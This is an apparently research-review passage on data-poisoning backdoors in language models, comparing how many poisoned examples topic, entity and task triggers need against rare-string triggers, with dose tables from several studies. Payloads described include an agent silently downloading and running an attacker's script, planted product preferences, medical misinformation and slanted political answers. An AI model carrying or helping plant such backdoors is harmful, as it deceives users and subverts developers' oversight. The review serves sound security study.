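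Some triggers are harder to compute than others. Krestnikov kept half of the training solutions wrong and varied the difficulty of the rule that determined the wrong answers. The rule used either one visible digit or the sum of two or three digits. Krestnikov then measured how a 474-million-parameter model split probability between the correct answer and the rule's wrong answer on new problems. The wrong answer received 35% of their combined probability when the rule used one digit, 11% with two digits and 8% with three. Harder rules had less influence at the same frequency, which suggests that a trigger requiring several steps of inference would need more poisoned examples. However, Krestnikov trained the models from scratch, and a pretrained model might already be able to make the inference.

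### What the model already knows

An abstract trigger might need fewer examples because the model probably already has an internal representation of a topic such as classical music, whereas a rare string has no meaning to it before poisoning. The attacker may only need to link the payload to that existing representation. The experiment with remarks about ducks is consistent with this, because the backdoor spread immediately from one remark to another on the same subject. But the experiment did not measure whether the existing representation reduced the number of poisoned examples needed.

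The advantage should be larger in fine-tuning than at the start of pretraining, when the model has no representation of the topic to build on. It may appear fairly early in pretraining, though. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that a fact's frequency in the training text strongly predicts whether the model recalls it, and that this relationship emerges early. Frequent mentions make an entity familiar to the model, but they also supply clean counterexamples. The easiest natural trigger may therefore be something the model learned well in pretraining but that rarely appears in the data containing the poison.

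Sometimes a model already associates the trigger with the target label, so the attacker needs no poisoned examples. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, point out that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a normally trained image classifier label it "tennis ball". They also built a backdoor by pasting hats onto pictures of cats, which made the classifier more likely to predict "cat" when a picture contained a hat. They argue that, without assumptions about the data, backdoor triggers are indistinguishable from ordinary features that predict a label.

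Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature's strength as the change in the model's output on inputs with that feature when training includes one more example of it. For a backdoor, this is the slope of the dose curve. They measured it by training 100,000 classifiers on random halves of an image dataset in which 1% of the images had a red square and the attacker's label. Adding poisoned images to training increased the effect on triggered images and did not affect clean ones. With another attack that poisoned 5% of the data, the slope was essentially zero, so more poison no longer made a difference. For a topic trigger, the slope would also depend on the response in the added example, because an example on the topic with a normal response would push the model away from the payload.

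A payload that suits the topic might be easier to attach than an arbitrary one. For example, an answer about tea might already praise a kettle, but it would almost never mention whales. Peinemann and colleagues describe an earlier proposal, the adaptability hypothesis, that a good backdoor shouldn't change the model's prediction too much.

The frequency formula shows why the benefit is ambiguous. If a share q of the m clean examples already shows the payload, the prediction becomes

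p = (n + qm)/(n + m)

With 10,000 clean mentions, a 50% success rate takes 10,000 poisoned examples if q = 0, but only 2,000 if q = 40%. In the second case, a clean model would already produce the payload 40% of the time, so the poison adds only 10 percentage points. Adding 50 points, from 40% to 90%, would take 50,000 poisoned examples. A fitting payload therefore needs fewer poisoned examples to reach a given success rate, but more to achieve a given improvement over a clean model.

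A related difficulty arises in clean-label attacks, where the poisoned input's label is correct, as when a positive film review contains the trigger and is labeled "positive". In a dirty-label attack, the attacker puts the trigger in a negative review and changes its label to "positive". Raghuram and colleagues note that clean-label attacks generally need higher poisoning rates. They poisoned about 5% of one class in their clean-label experiments and 0.2–0.5% in their dirty-label ones.

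Khaddaj and colleagues found a difference in the same direction with image attacks. Their clean-label attack at a 1.5% poisoning rate left the classifier 76% accurate on triggered images, while two dirty-label attacks at the same rate cut accuracy to 20% and 50%. This is probably because the model can already predict a clean-label input's label from the rest of the input, so it gains little from using the trigger. With log-loss, each example pushes up the payload's log-odds in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives the payload, so the push is small when the payload is already likely. However, these comparisons concern how well the payload fits the poisoned input, not how well it fits the trigger's topic.

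Varied contexts might also help an abstract trigger. If a rare string always appears at the end of a question, the model may learn to respond to it only there. A topic naturally appears in many kinds of question, so the topic itself is the most reliable clue to the payload. But varied poison also looks more like clean text, so more clean examples act as counterexamples to a topic trigger, which raises the effective m.

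Raghuram and colleagues' experiments with trigger placement only partly support the idea that varied contexts help a backdoor work. They used a 5% poisoning rate throughout. When their trigger phrase always came at the end of the poisoned reviews, it succeeded 99% of the time at the end of a test review but 35% of the time in random positions. When they placed it randomly in training, success was much more even, at 64–70% wherever it appeared in the test reviews. But always placing it after the tenth word in training worked better than random placement, with success between 83% and 97% across the same test positions.

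## In pretraining, do naturally occurring triggers need more poison than a rare string?

In the most direct comparison in pretraining, Hu and colleagues gave two triggers the same amount of poison, and file paths containing a company's name set off the backdoor far more often than a row of unusual full stops. This is the opposite of what we would expect if clean text works against a trigger, because a trigger in everyday use should then need more poison than a string nobody writes. But the test prompts suited the paths much better, and both triggers failed at low doses. Attempts to poison a model's output about a subject have mostly had weaker effects, although their payloads were also different.

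### A company's file paths against a row of full stops

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or about 500,000 documents, since 0.01% was 50,000 documents in their lower-dose runs.

They then trained each model to act as an agent that answers requests by issuing commands on the user's computer. This post-training contained no poison. It used more than 140,000 instructions with suitable responses, then about 9,400 pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on 200 command-line tasks. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it.

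The researchers wrote about 1,000 test prompts for each trigger and gave the model 32 tries at each prompt. Their main measure is the share of prompts on which at least one try produced the payload. They justify this measure by arguing that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The single-try rate is more comparable to the attack success rate in other experiments. The table gives both rates after all post-training, averaged over three training runs, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets.

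| Model size | Trigger | At least one success in 32 tries | Success on a single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2%) |
| 0.6 billion | Company paths | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7%) |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1%) |
| 1.7 billion | Company paths | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7%) |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0%) |
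| 4 billion | Company paths | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8%) |

In the largest model, the paths scored about 9 times as high as the rare string on the 32-try measure and 28 times as high on a single try. Chance differences between training runs can't explain this gap, since even the worst path run did far better than the best rare-string run. In the smallest model, the two triggers' ranges overlap, so it is less certain which works better.

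The rare string's successes were also concentrated on a few prompts. If it had worked 1.8% of the time on every prompt, roughly 40% of prompts would have had at least one success in 32 tries. Only 10.5% did, so on most prompts the trigger failed in all 32 tries.

The backdoor fired more often after post-training. Right after pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models produced the payload on 0.4% of the rare-string prompts and 30.2% of the path prompts in 32 tries, and the three path runs ranged from 1.3% to 85%. Hu and colleagues attribute the low figures to the chat format, which the models had not yet learned. The first stage of fine-tuning raised the rates to 13.1% for the rare string and 92.0% for paths, and the two later stages changed them only slightly.

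The path figures come from 982 paths that don't appear in the poisoned documents. In the largest model, the single-try rate was 50.9% for these new paths and 50.0% for paths from the poisoned documents. An attacker therefore doesn't need separate poison for each path, at least when all the paths share one distinctive word.

### Stating a rule or demonstrating it

All these results come from documents that state the backdoor's rule in ordinary prose, in the style of a manual page, a forum answer or a note about a software change. Hu and colleagues also tried demonstrating the behaviour with mock conversations in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the payload. The attacker wouldn't know the developer's chat format, so the researchers used 32 others.

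Poisoned documents that only demonstrated the behavior hardly worked. In the largest model, with the same share of poisoned tokens, the company paths succeeded at least once in 32 tries on 3.2% of prompts with demonstrations, compared with 92.7% when the documents stated the rule. For the rare string, the rates were 0.0% with demonstrations and 10.5% with the stated rule. On a single try, the demonstrated path trigger worked about 0.1% of the time.

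The way the poison was written thus mattered at least as much as the choice of trigger. A comparison that stated the rule for one trigger and demonstrated it for the other could have produced almost any ranking. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations in post-training easily overwrite a demonstrated response but don't correct a stated rule, which works more like a piece of knowledge. This is a hypothesis. The rule documents may also have worked better because they were more varied, as Hu and colleagues wrote them in 50 styles and the demonstrations in 20.

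A stated rule may be a better fit for paths than for a meaningless string. A note about a server can plausibly say that a certain configuration file calls for an installation script, but it is harder to give a sensible reason why a row of full stops would. If a model learns plausible rules more readily, part of the paths' advantage comes from the fit between trigger and payload, and might disappear with a payload such as gibberish.

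### Low doses of both triggers

The following table combines the full-dose results with those from Hu and colleagues' smaller experiments. It shows the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 tries, measured after all post-training.

| Trigger and model size | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents | About 500,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string, 0.6 billion | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
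| Rare string, 1.7 billion | 0.0% | not run | 20.8% | 4.0% |
| Rare string, 4 billion | not run | 1.4% | 0.8% | 10.5% |
| Company paths, 0.6 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% | not run | 13.1% |
| Company paths, 1.7 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% | not run | 51.9% |
| Company paths, 4 billion | 0.0% | not run | not run | 92.7% |

The last column shows averages of three runs, while every other figure comes from a single run. In the low-dose runs, the two smaller models also trained on less clean text, 15 billion and 40 billion tokens instead of 100 billion.

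With 250 documents, both triggers failed in every model tested. Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor worked at that dose, but its payload was much simpler and they measured it before any post-training. With 2,500 documents, the rare string reached at most 1.4% and the paths were at zero by the end of post-training. Only the smallest model was tested with both triggers at that dose, and the difference there, 0.1% against 0.0%, is about one prompt in a thousand.

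More poison didn't always mean more success. The largest model did slightly better with 2,500 rare-string documents than with 50,000, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise between single runs. The reversal was bigger in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, whose success rate was 20.8% with 50,000 documents but averaged 4.0% with 500,000, even though the larger dose was also a larger share of its training text. Its three full-dose runs ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%, so a single run is weak evidence of the true curve at any dose.

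The experiment therefore leaves the minimum dose at which the paths work uncertain. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, it lies between 2,500 and 500,000 documents, and nobody tested the paths at 50,000. In the largest model, about 500,000 documents were enough for the paths to reach 90% success in 32 tries, but too few for the rare string. Neither trigger reached 90% on a single try at any dose tested.

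### How much of the gap comes from the test prompts

The path prompts were requests to set up a computer system. In one printed example, the user wants to start a group of servers with a remote setup script because the local configuration is out of date. Downloading and running a script is a reasonable response, so the backdoor mainly has to supply the attacker's address. The rare-string prompts were requests for routine work on files, logs, processes and disks, where a command to download and run a script would be out of place.

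Hu and colleagues created this difference on purpose. For the rare string, they rejected any task that might act as a trigger by itself, including requests to download, install or start something, so that test isolates the effect of the string. The path prompts were requests of exactly this kind. Some of the paths' success could therefore come from the request rather than the company's name.

An unpoisoned model never produced the payload on either set of prompts, but the scoring counted only commands containing the attacker's address, which the model had no way of knowing. The control therefore doesn't show how often the model would download and run some other script when asked to set up a server. If it did so often, the poison would have had to change only the address in a command the model was already inclined to write.

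The trigger's position in the prompt explains much less. Moving the rare string from its block of background text to a random point in the task raised success in the largest model from 10.5% to 12.5%. Both versions used the same tasks, so the string was still attached to requests unrelated to the payload.

Testing the path models on near-miss inputs would show what they had learned, but Hu and colleagues report no tests of paths naming other companies or of setup requests without a company path. The models produced no payloads on 300 ordinary command-line requests, but those requests resemble the trigger much less. A model that responded to any company's path, or to any setup request that mentioned a path, could have passed that test and scored equally well on the unseen paths.

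The researchers ran a closer control for the rare string. They kept the tasks and background text but replaced the string with a neutral identifier, and the payload appeared in at most 0.06% of responses. The paths have the higher success rate, but the evidence that the payload depends on the trigger itself is stronger for the rare string, so the two results don't allow a fair comparison of doses.

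Separating the effect of the trigger from that of the request would require a crossed design, with the row of full stops placed in setup requests and the company paths in routine file tasks. If the paths kept their advantage in both kinds of request, the trigger itself would be responsible.

Even then, the experiment would be weak evidence about topics, because every path contains the same word, the company's name. Ordinary web pages may mention the company often, but they probably contain few file paths with its name, and the researchers made up all the paths they used. The poison therefore had little of the competition from clean text that should make a popular subject a difficult trigger.

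### Poisoning a preference between two named things

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested three attacks triggered by an inserted string and one that used no inserted string. The string-triggered attacks aimed to make the model produce gibberish, repeat the user's prompt, or comply with harmful requests. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then fine-tuned the models into chatbots on clean data.

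In the fourth attack, belief manipulation, the poison trained the model to favour one item over another whenever a user compared the two. Some comparisons were between products, such as HP and Epson printers, and others were factual, such as which of two mountains is higher. Zhang and colleagues don't call this a backdoor, because it affects everyone who asks about the subject. But the comparison fits this report's definition of a semantic trigger, and the false or biased answer is the payload.

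The poison covered 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, with 40 questions about each comparison, and the test used ten new questions per comparison. An attack counted as successful if the model assigned a higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's choice than to the opposite answer. After post-training, the poisoned models favoured the attacker's choice more often than clean models on both products and facts. One of the 7-billion-parameter models produced an answer in which California was larger than Texas, with invented areas for both states.

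The string-triggered attacks had the same poisoning rate but very different results. The gibberish attack worked on up to 100% of prompts. In models with more than a billion parameters, prompt repetition leaked more text than a hand-written extraction request did. The attack on safety training did not measurably change how often the models gave unsafe answers, although it made their responses less coherent. Attacks that all used a string as the trigger therefore ranged from near-total success to failure depending on the payload, so belief manipulation's smaller effect can't be attributed to its trigger.

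The poison made up 0.1% of 100 billion training tokens, or 100 million tokens, and covered 100 comparisons. If the researchers divided it evenly, each comparison got a million tokens, or 0.001% of the training text. That is also the lowest rate at which the gibberish attack clearly persisted through post-training. By this count, shifting a preference took no more poison than installing a string trigger, but shifting probabilities is much easier than producing gibberish on nearly every prompt. Zhang and colleagues tried lower rates only for gibberish, so their results don't show how little poison is needed to shift a preference.

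Bordt and Pawelczyk later replicated the gibberish and prompt-repetition attacks in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but not belief manipulation. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues repeated the belief-manipulation attack with several amounts of poison in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), which studied whether an attacker could plant poison through comments on public web pages and how those comments would affect a model.

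The researchers used three of the earlier comparisons: Citroën with Renault, Boeing with Airbus, and Pfizer with Moderna. For each, they repeated 40 short questions and answers until these made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. To test them, the researchers compared each new answer with the same answer after swapping the two names. Before fine-tuning, clean models favoured the attacker's choice 52–55% of the time, close to chance.

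Graf and colleagues report the doses as rates, but the results are much easier to read when the doses are given as numbers of poisoned tokens. The table shows some of their models before fine-tuning, ordered by amount of poison.

| Poisoned tokens (approximate) | Model size | Poisoning rate | Rise over clean model, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 |
| 104,000 | 260 million | 0.001% | 6.5 |
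| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 |
| 1 million | 260 million | 0.01% | 15.1 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 18.7 |
| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 |

The number of poisoned tokens predicts the effect much better than their share of the training data does. With between 260,000 and 284,000 poisoned tokens, the 65-million-parameter model moved by 9.5 points and the 709-million-parameter model by 11.1, though the larger one had trained on about eleven times as much clean text. The near-constant number of poisoned examples that Souly and colleagues found for rare strings may therefore extend to preferences between well-known companies.

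That is surprising if clean mentions compete with the poison, since a larger corpus should contain more ordinary text about Citroën and Renault. Perhaps the larger models learned faster, which offset the extra competition. Or there may have been little competition, because most pages that mention both companies don't say which is better. Graf and colleagues didn't vary corpus size separately from model size, so their results fit either explanation.

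The effect also levelled off at about 2.6 million tokens of poison, with the models favouring the attacker's choice only 70–74% of the time. A preference attack that had to reach 90% would have failed at every dose. The extra poison repeated the same 40 texts, so a wider range of texts might have raised the maximum.

Whether this attack needs more poison than a rare string depends on how the poison is counted. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, and a similar number produced more than half of the eventual effect in the preference experiment. But the preference texts average about 38 words, so that many tokens would amount to roughly 8,000 exposures, compared with 250 for the rare string. The preference experiment used fewer distinct poisoned examples than the rare-string experiment (40 versus 250).

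In the largest model, little of the preference survived fine-tuning on clean instructions. The increase over a clean model fell to between 2.3 and 3.3 points, and the highest dose had no more effect than the middle one. Zhang and colleagues had found that the preferences they implanted persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters, after different post-training. The wording of the poison doesn't seem to explain why it worked before fine-tuning, because Graf and colleagues got similar results at that stage when they removed the speaker labels.

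### Misinformation on a subject that clean text covers heavily

Medical misinformation, which Alber and colleagues tested in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* article, comes closer to a pure topic trigger, since people can ask about vaccines without using any particular phrase. The training data also contains plenty of accurate text on medicine. Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* reports that the 60 medical topics the researchers considered averaged well over 200,000 mentions each.

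Their smallest vaccine attack replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, using 2,000 false articles, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that this increased harmful completions by 4.8% and did not change results on standard language benchmarks. Kowatek reports that more than 7% of answers were harmful at this dose, and more than 10% when misinformation made up 0.01% of the training data. Those percentages include any harmful answers an unpoisoned model would have given.

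Poisoning 2,000 articles changed a small share of answers, whereas 250 documents were enough to make a rare string produce gibberish. This is the clearest sign in pretraining that a topic may need more poison than a rare string. But the two attacks also had different payloads. A false medical claim has to compete with what the model has learned about medicine, and a judge has to recognise it as harmful, while gibberish is easy to produce and detect. Alber and colleagues did not test a rare string as the trigger for the same false claims.

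The frequency formula roughly estimates the effect of competition alone. With 200,000 clean mentions, 20,000 poisoned articles would give the false claim a probability of about 9%, and 2,000 would give it about 1%. The reported totals fell much less when the dose dropped tenfold, from just over 10% to just over 7%. A background level of harmful answers could account for part of the difference. The calculation also counts each article as one mention, although an article may mention vaccines many times and make several separate claims.

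Kowatek also describes an increase in harmful answers on medical topics that the attack had not targeted. An attacker who wanted to change only the vaccine answers would need some way to limit this effect, and contrastive examples would add to the amount of training text the attacker had to supply.

Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would need 40,000 articles. They assumed that the poisoning rate has to stay constant, so twenty times as much training text requires twenty times as many articles. This is reasonable if accurate articles about vaccines compete with false ones, because a larger corpus contains more articles about vaccines and more corrections of false claims. But 40,000 is a large overestimate if topics behave like rare strings, or like the car and aircraft makers in Graf and colleagues'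 experiment. Training models of one size on corpora of different lengths, each with the same 2,000 false articles, would show which possibility is closer to the truth.

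## In fine-tuning, do topics, entities and tasks need more poison than inserted tokens?

In fine-tuning, a topic can work as a trigger with a few dozen poisoned examples, about as many as a rare string needs, if the rest of the dataset hardly mentions the topic. More poisoned examples are needed when clean examples also cover the topic. In an experiment that varied the number of clean examples about Joe Biden, the backdoor weakened at close to the rate the frequency formula predicts. Direct comparisons of token and topic triggers are less informative because the researchers usually also changed the source of the poisoned responses or the training method.

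### Sentence structure, style and names

Inserted words are conspicuous, so researchers tried hiding the trigger in a sentence's structure. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) poisoned text classifiers with sentences that a paraphrasing program had rewritten to open with a subordinate clause, as in "When the lights came up, the audience left". It reports a success rate of almost 100%, about the same as with inserted words. *Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi and five co-authors, 2021) used writing style as the trigger, rewriting text as poetry or in the style of the Bible. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) reports a success rate above 90% for that attack.

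These attacks used a lot of poison. The data released with *Hidden Killer* has a poisoning rate of 20%, or 1,000 examples in a dataset of 5,000. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes more recent tests with a rare word, a fixed phrase and the same grammatical pattern, each applied to 10% of the examples outside the attacker's target class. At rates this high, every trigger may be close to its maximum success rate, so equal success doesn't show that they need equal amounts of poison. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) describes syntax and style triggers as less effective than single words, and a difference like that could easily disappear at a poisoning rate of 20%.

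The grammatical pattern was also chosen to be uncommon, which kept the number of clean counterexamples low. The style results need Shen and colleagues' correction for the clean model's errors on rewritten text.

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, used a famous name, James Bond, as the trigger. They fine-tuned T5 language models on about 500 examples from each of ten sentiment and toxicity datasets, and spread the poisoned examples over five of those datasets. The attack was meant to make the models label any text that mentioned Bond as positive. They tested it on negative texts from 13 other datasets, with Bond's name added.

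With 100 poisoned examples and ten passes over the data, a 3-billion-parameter model labelled 92.8% of these texts positive. After two passes, it labelled 21.4% positive. The poison was also much weaker when its labels were correct, with a success rate of 55.6% for 100 examples and 77.6% for 400.

James Bond is an entity, but the name itself appeared in the poisoned examples and the test texts, so the model could treat it as a fixed phrase. The name was probably also very rare in the clean examples. Still, the experiment suggests that a phrase's meaning from pretraining is only a small obstacle, since Wan and colleagues turned even "this talentless actor" into a trigger for positive labels with 100 poisoned examples. This fits the expectation that clean mentions in the pretraining data stop counteracting the poison once fine-tuning begins.

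A second experiment shows that a backdoor's effect depends on more than the number of poisoned examples. This time the backdoor was meant to produce useless answers to any kind of task, and the researchers always used 756 poisoned examples but varied how many tasks they covered. When the examples covered two tasks, adding the trigger lowered scores on unfamiliar tasks by 10.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1 points for an unpoisoned model. When they covered 36 tasks, scores fell by 42.9 to 46.0 points.

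### A rare word and an everyday phrase at four doses

In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) come close to providing dose curves for both inserted words and ordinary language. They added 10, 50, 100 or 200 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones from Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions and responses, and took their training settings from an earlier benchmark, BackdoorLLM. In one set of experiments, the backdoor was meant to make the model recommend McDonald's, and the trigger was either a rare word or the phrase "fast food". The table averages the attack success rates for three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

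| Trigger | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples | 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word at the start of the prompt | 41% | 78% | 96% | 98% |
| Rare word at a random position | 42% | 73% | 84% | 95% |
| The phrase "fast food" | 46% | 68% | 88% | 95% |

The position of the rare word mattered about as much as the choice between a word and a phrase. The word passed 90% success by 100 poisoned examples when it was at the start of the prompt, but it needed between 100 and 200 at a random position, and so did the phrase. The phrase was at least as effective on OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o-mini, where 10 poisoned examples gave 47% success and 100 gave 98%.

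Some of the phrase's success may not come from the poison, because a clean model might also recommend McDonald's to someone who asks about fast food. Li and colleagues also tried a payload without that advantage, the false claim that McDonald's is a famous AI company. With 100 poisoned examples, the average success rate was 96% for the rare word at the start, 82% for the word at random positions, and 80% for a natural phrase. The phrase's success rate varied widely between models, reaching 100% in Mistral but 44% in Qwen.

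Natural wording also did worse in long inputs. When the researchers hid trigger sentences in the abstracts of research papers to make a model recommend acceptance, the attack's success rate reached only 56% with half of the training examples poisoned. They suspect the papers' length weakened the trigger.

The semantic triggers that Li and colleagues tested are fixed phrases such as "fast food", and a model could learn that phrase without learning to respond to a question about burger chains. The curves show that an everyday phrase needs about as much poison as a rare word when the dataset is small and the phrase rarely appears in clean examples. They don't show whether a topic also needs about as much.

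### A politician as the trigger

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) used a topic as the trigger in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*. When asked about the topic, the model answers as if the user had added a hidden instruction, such as one to describe Joe Biden negatively. The poisoned questions discuss the topic in many different ways, and the researchers excluded test questions whose wording was too similar to theirs. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a more capable "teacher" model, wrote the poisoned answers while following the instruction.

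The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model for three passes over the full Alpaca dataset of 52,000 examples, 520 of them poisoned. The table shows how often the answers to 200 test questions per topic were negative.

| Topic | Clean model | Poisoned model | Teacher given the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0% | 44.5% | 44.0% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 32.0% | 34.0% |

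The payload explains most of the gap between the 44.5% success rate and the 95% or more that a rare word can reach. The teacher was negative about Biden only 44.0% of the time even when told to be, because some questions, such as which president he served under as vice president, leave little room for criticism. The poisoned model was negative about as often as the teacher, so it had in effect learned all it could from the poisoned answers.

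With 26 poisoned examples rather than 520, 26% of answers about Biden were already negative. With 52, the share was 40%, about nine-tenths of the maximum. Training made three passes over the data, so 52 examples gave 156 exposures. Souly and colleagues' GPT-3.5 models needed 50 to 90 exposures to pass 80% success with a Latin phrase and a switch of language. The models, payloads and learning rates differed, so the two thresholds could be close by chance. Still, the topic didn't need ten or a hundred times as much poison as the string.

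Yan and colleagues suggest that abortion was the hardest topic to steer because pretraining data contains so much discussion of it, whereas OpenAI was a fairly new subject. A simpler explanation is that most of the difference between the two topics was already present in the poisoned answers, since the poisoned model reached about 94% of the teacher's rate on both.

Their explanation fits better when training changes the model less. The researchers repeated the experiment with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. At the same dose, negative answers rose from 1.5% to 33.0% for Biden but only from 12.5% to 16.0% for abortion. A heavily discussed topic may therefore need more poison under some training methods, although the researchers didn't test a range of doses with LoRA.

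### Two tasks as triggers

Yan and colleagues also used tasks as triggers, and the payload again made a large difference. In one case, the trigger was a request for Python code and the payload was an irrelevant line that prints a fixed message. The line began to appear at 260 poisoned examples, ten times the smallest number that worked for Biden. With 520, it appeared in 39.6% of answers, while the teacher included it in 95.7% when told to.

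In the other case, the trigger was a maths problem and the payload was step-by-step reasoning, which is useful rather than harmful. At the same 1% poisoning rate, the average answer more than tripled in length and was slightly longer than the teacher's own step-by-step answers. The model learned this payload far more completely than the printed line. Reasoning is a natural part of solving a maths problem, whereas the printed line was unrelated to the surrounding code and had no fixed position.

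The Python test was also harder because the backdoor had to carry over to a different format. In the poisoned examples, the task was to write code from a description, but in the test it was to complete unfinished code. A string inserted into both formats would have made this transfer easier.

### Adding normal answers about the topic

The Alpaca dataset contains only seven instructions that mention Joe Biden, so the poisoned examples had few normal ones to compete with. It contains 131 instructions about Python. To test the effect of normal examples, Yan and colleagues kept the number of poisoned examples at 260 and varied the number of normal ones on the same subject.

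The table compares their results with the frequency formula, n/(n + m). The payload has a ceiling well below 100%, so the predictions start from the observed rate in the top row and fall in proportion to the formula. In every row, the Biden columns include the seven original mentions in addition to the number shown.

| Clean examples on the subject | Biden, observed | Biden, predicted | Python, observed | Python, predicted |
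|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.5% | 44.5% | 29.3% | 29.3% |
| About 130 | 29.0% | 30% | 17.1% | 19% |
| 260 | 21.5% | 23% | 14.0% | 15% |
| 390 | 14.5% | 18% | 5.5% | 12% |
| 520 | 13.0% | 15% | 1.2% | 10% |

For Biden, the formula is accurate to within about four percentage points. This is the best direct evidence that clean counterexamples make topics harder to use as triggers, because the trigger, payload, model and number of poisoned examples all stayed the same.

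For Python, the predictions are close until there are as many clean examples as poisoned ones, after which the backdoor nearly disappears. This may be because the model usually output its most likely continuation, which would have been normal code once normal code outnumbered the payload. A negative tone can vary in degree, so it may fade more gradually.

These results also suggest how many more poisoned examples an attacker needs when clean examples compete with them. With 527 normal answers about Biden in the dataset, the formula implies that the attacker would need about 1,050 poisoned examples to reach two-thirds of the maximum effect. With only the original seven normal answers, the attacker would need 14, though that is probably too few for the model to learn the association at all. Yan and colleagues point out that a developer can easily add clean code in popular programming languages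 but can't cover every controversial subject.

### Topics against tokens in one model

Das and colleagues compared token and topic triggers in the same model, Llama-2-7b-chat, using Yan and colleagues' three topics. They assumed the attacker was the company that builds the model, so the poison could make up 5% to 100% of the training examples. Even the lowest rate is fifty times the 0.1% at which Yan and colleagues' Biden trigger was already near its maximum effect.

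The token triggers were twelve ordinary words, including "truck" and "honestly". One method, the Composite Backdoor Attack, requires several trigger words in different parts of the prompt. Another, EmbedX, poisons the data and also adjusts how the model represents the trigger words internally. The methods for the topic triggers were virtual prompt injection, plain fine-tuning, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

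GPT-5-nano rated each answer's negativity from 0 to 10, and the researchers divided the result by 10. The scores show average negativity, so 0.40 doesn't mean 40% of answers were negative. The clean model scored 0.13. The table averages scores across the three topics for models trained to be negative, and leaves out a variant that joined a normal answer to each poisoned one.

| Trigger and method | 5% poisoned | 33% | 50% | 100% |
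|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token, Composite Backdoor Attack | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Token, EmbedX | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Topic, virtual prompt injection | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Topic, plain fine-tuning | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Topic, DPO | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers are generally better at making a model negative. But this advantage depends heavily on virtual prompt injection, the only method that used poisoned answers from GPT-4 rather than from Llama-2 itself. At a 5% poisoning rate, virtual prompt injection scored 0.40, while plain fine-tuning with the same trigger topics scored 0.13, no higher than the clean model. Excluding virtual prompt injection, no token method and topic method differed by that much at the same rate. Das and colleagues attribute virtual prompt injection's success to its better training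 data.

The DPO average at 5% is also misleading. It comes mainly from a score of 0.61 on Biden, and that model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had fallen from 46% to 21%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The model was badly damaged, so its negativity is weak evidence of how well it had learned the trigger.

The rise from 0.14 to 0.42 for plain fine-tuning at 100% may also have come from losing the contrast between triggered and ordinary prompts. At that rate, the model has no clean examples from which to learn when to behave normally. It could become negative about everything and still score well, because the prompts used to measure the backdoor were all about the chosen topics. MMLU wouldn't detect this, since it measures whether answers are correct, not their tone.

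In Das and colleagues' design, a token-triggered prompt is a question about the topic with the trigger words added. A model could learn to respond to the topic, the words or both, so the comparison is between a topic alone and a topic with extra words. The clean prompts contained no trigger, so the topic-triggered models saw no normal answers on their topic to offset the poisoned ones.

Training also differed, because the researchers ran each earlier attack with its original code and settings but used two passes for plain fine-tuning and three for DPO. They report the amount of poison as ratios, which don't show how many poisoned examples each method needed. Petrowitsch and colleagues' experiment with remarks about whales is still the better matched comparison.

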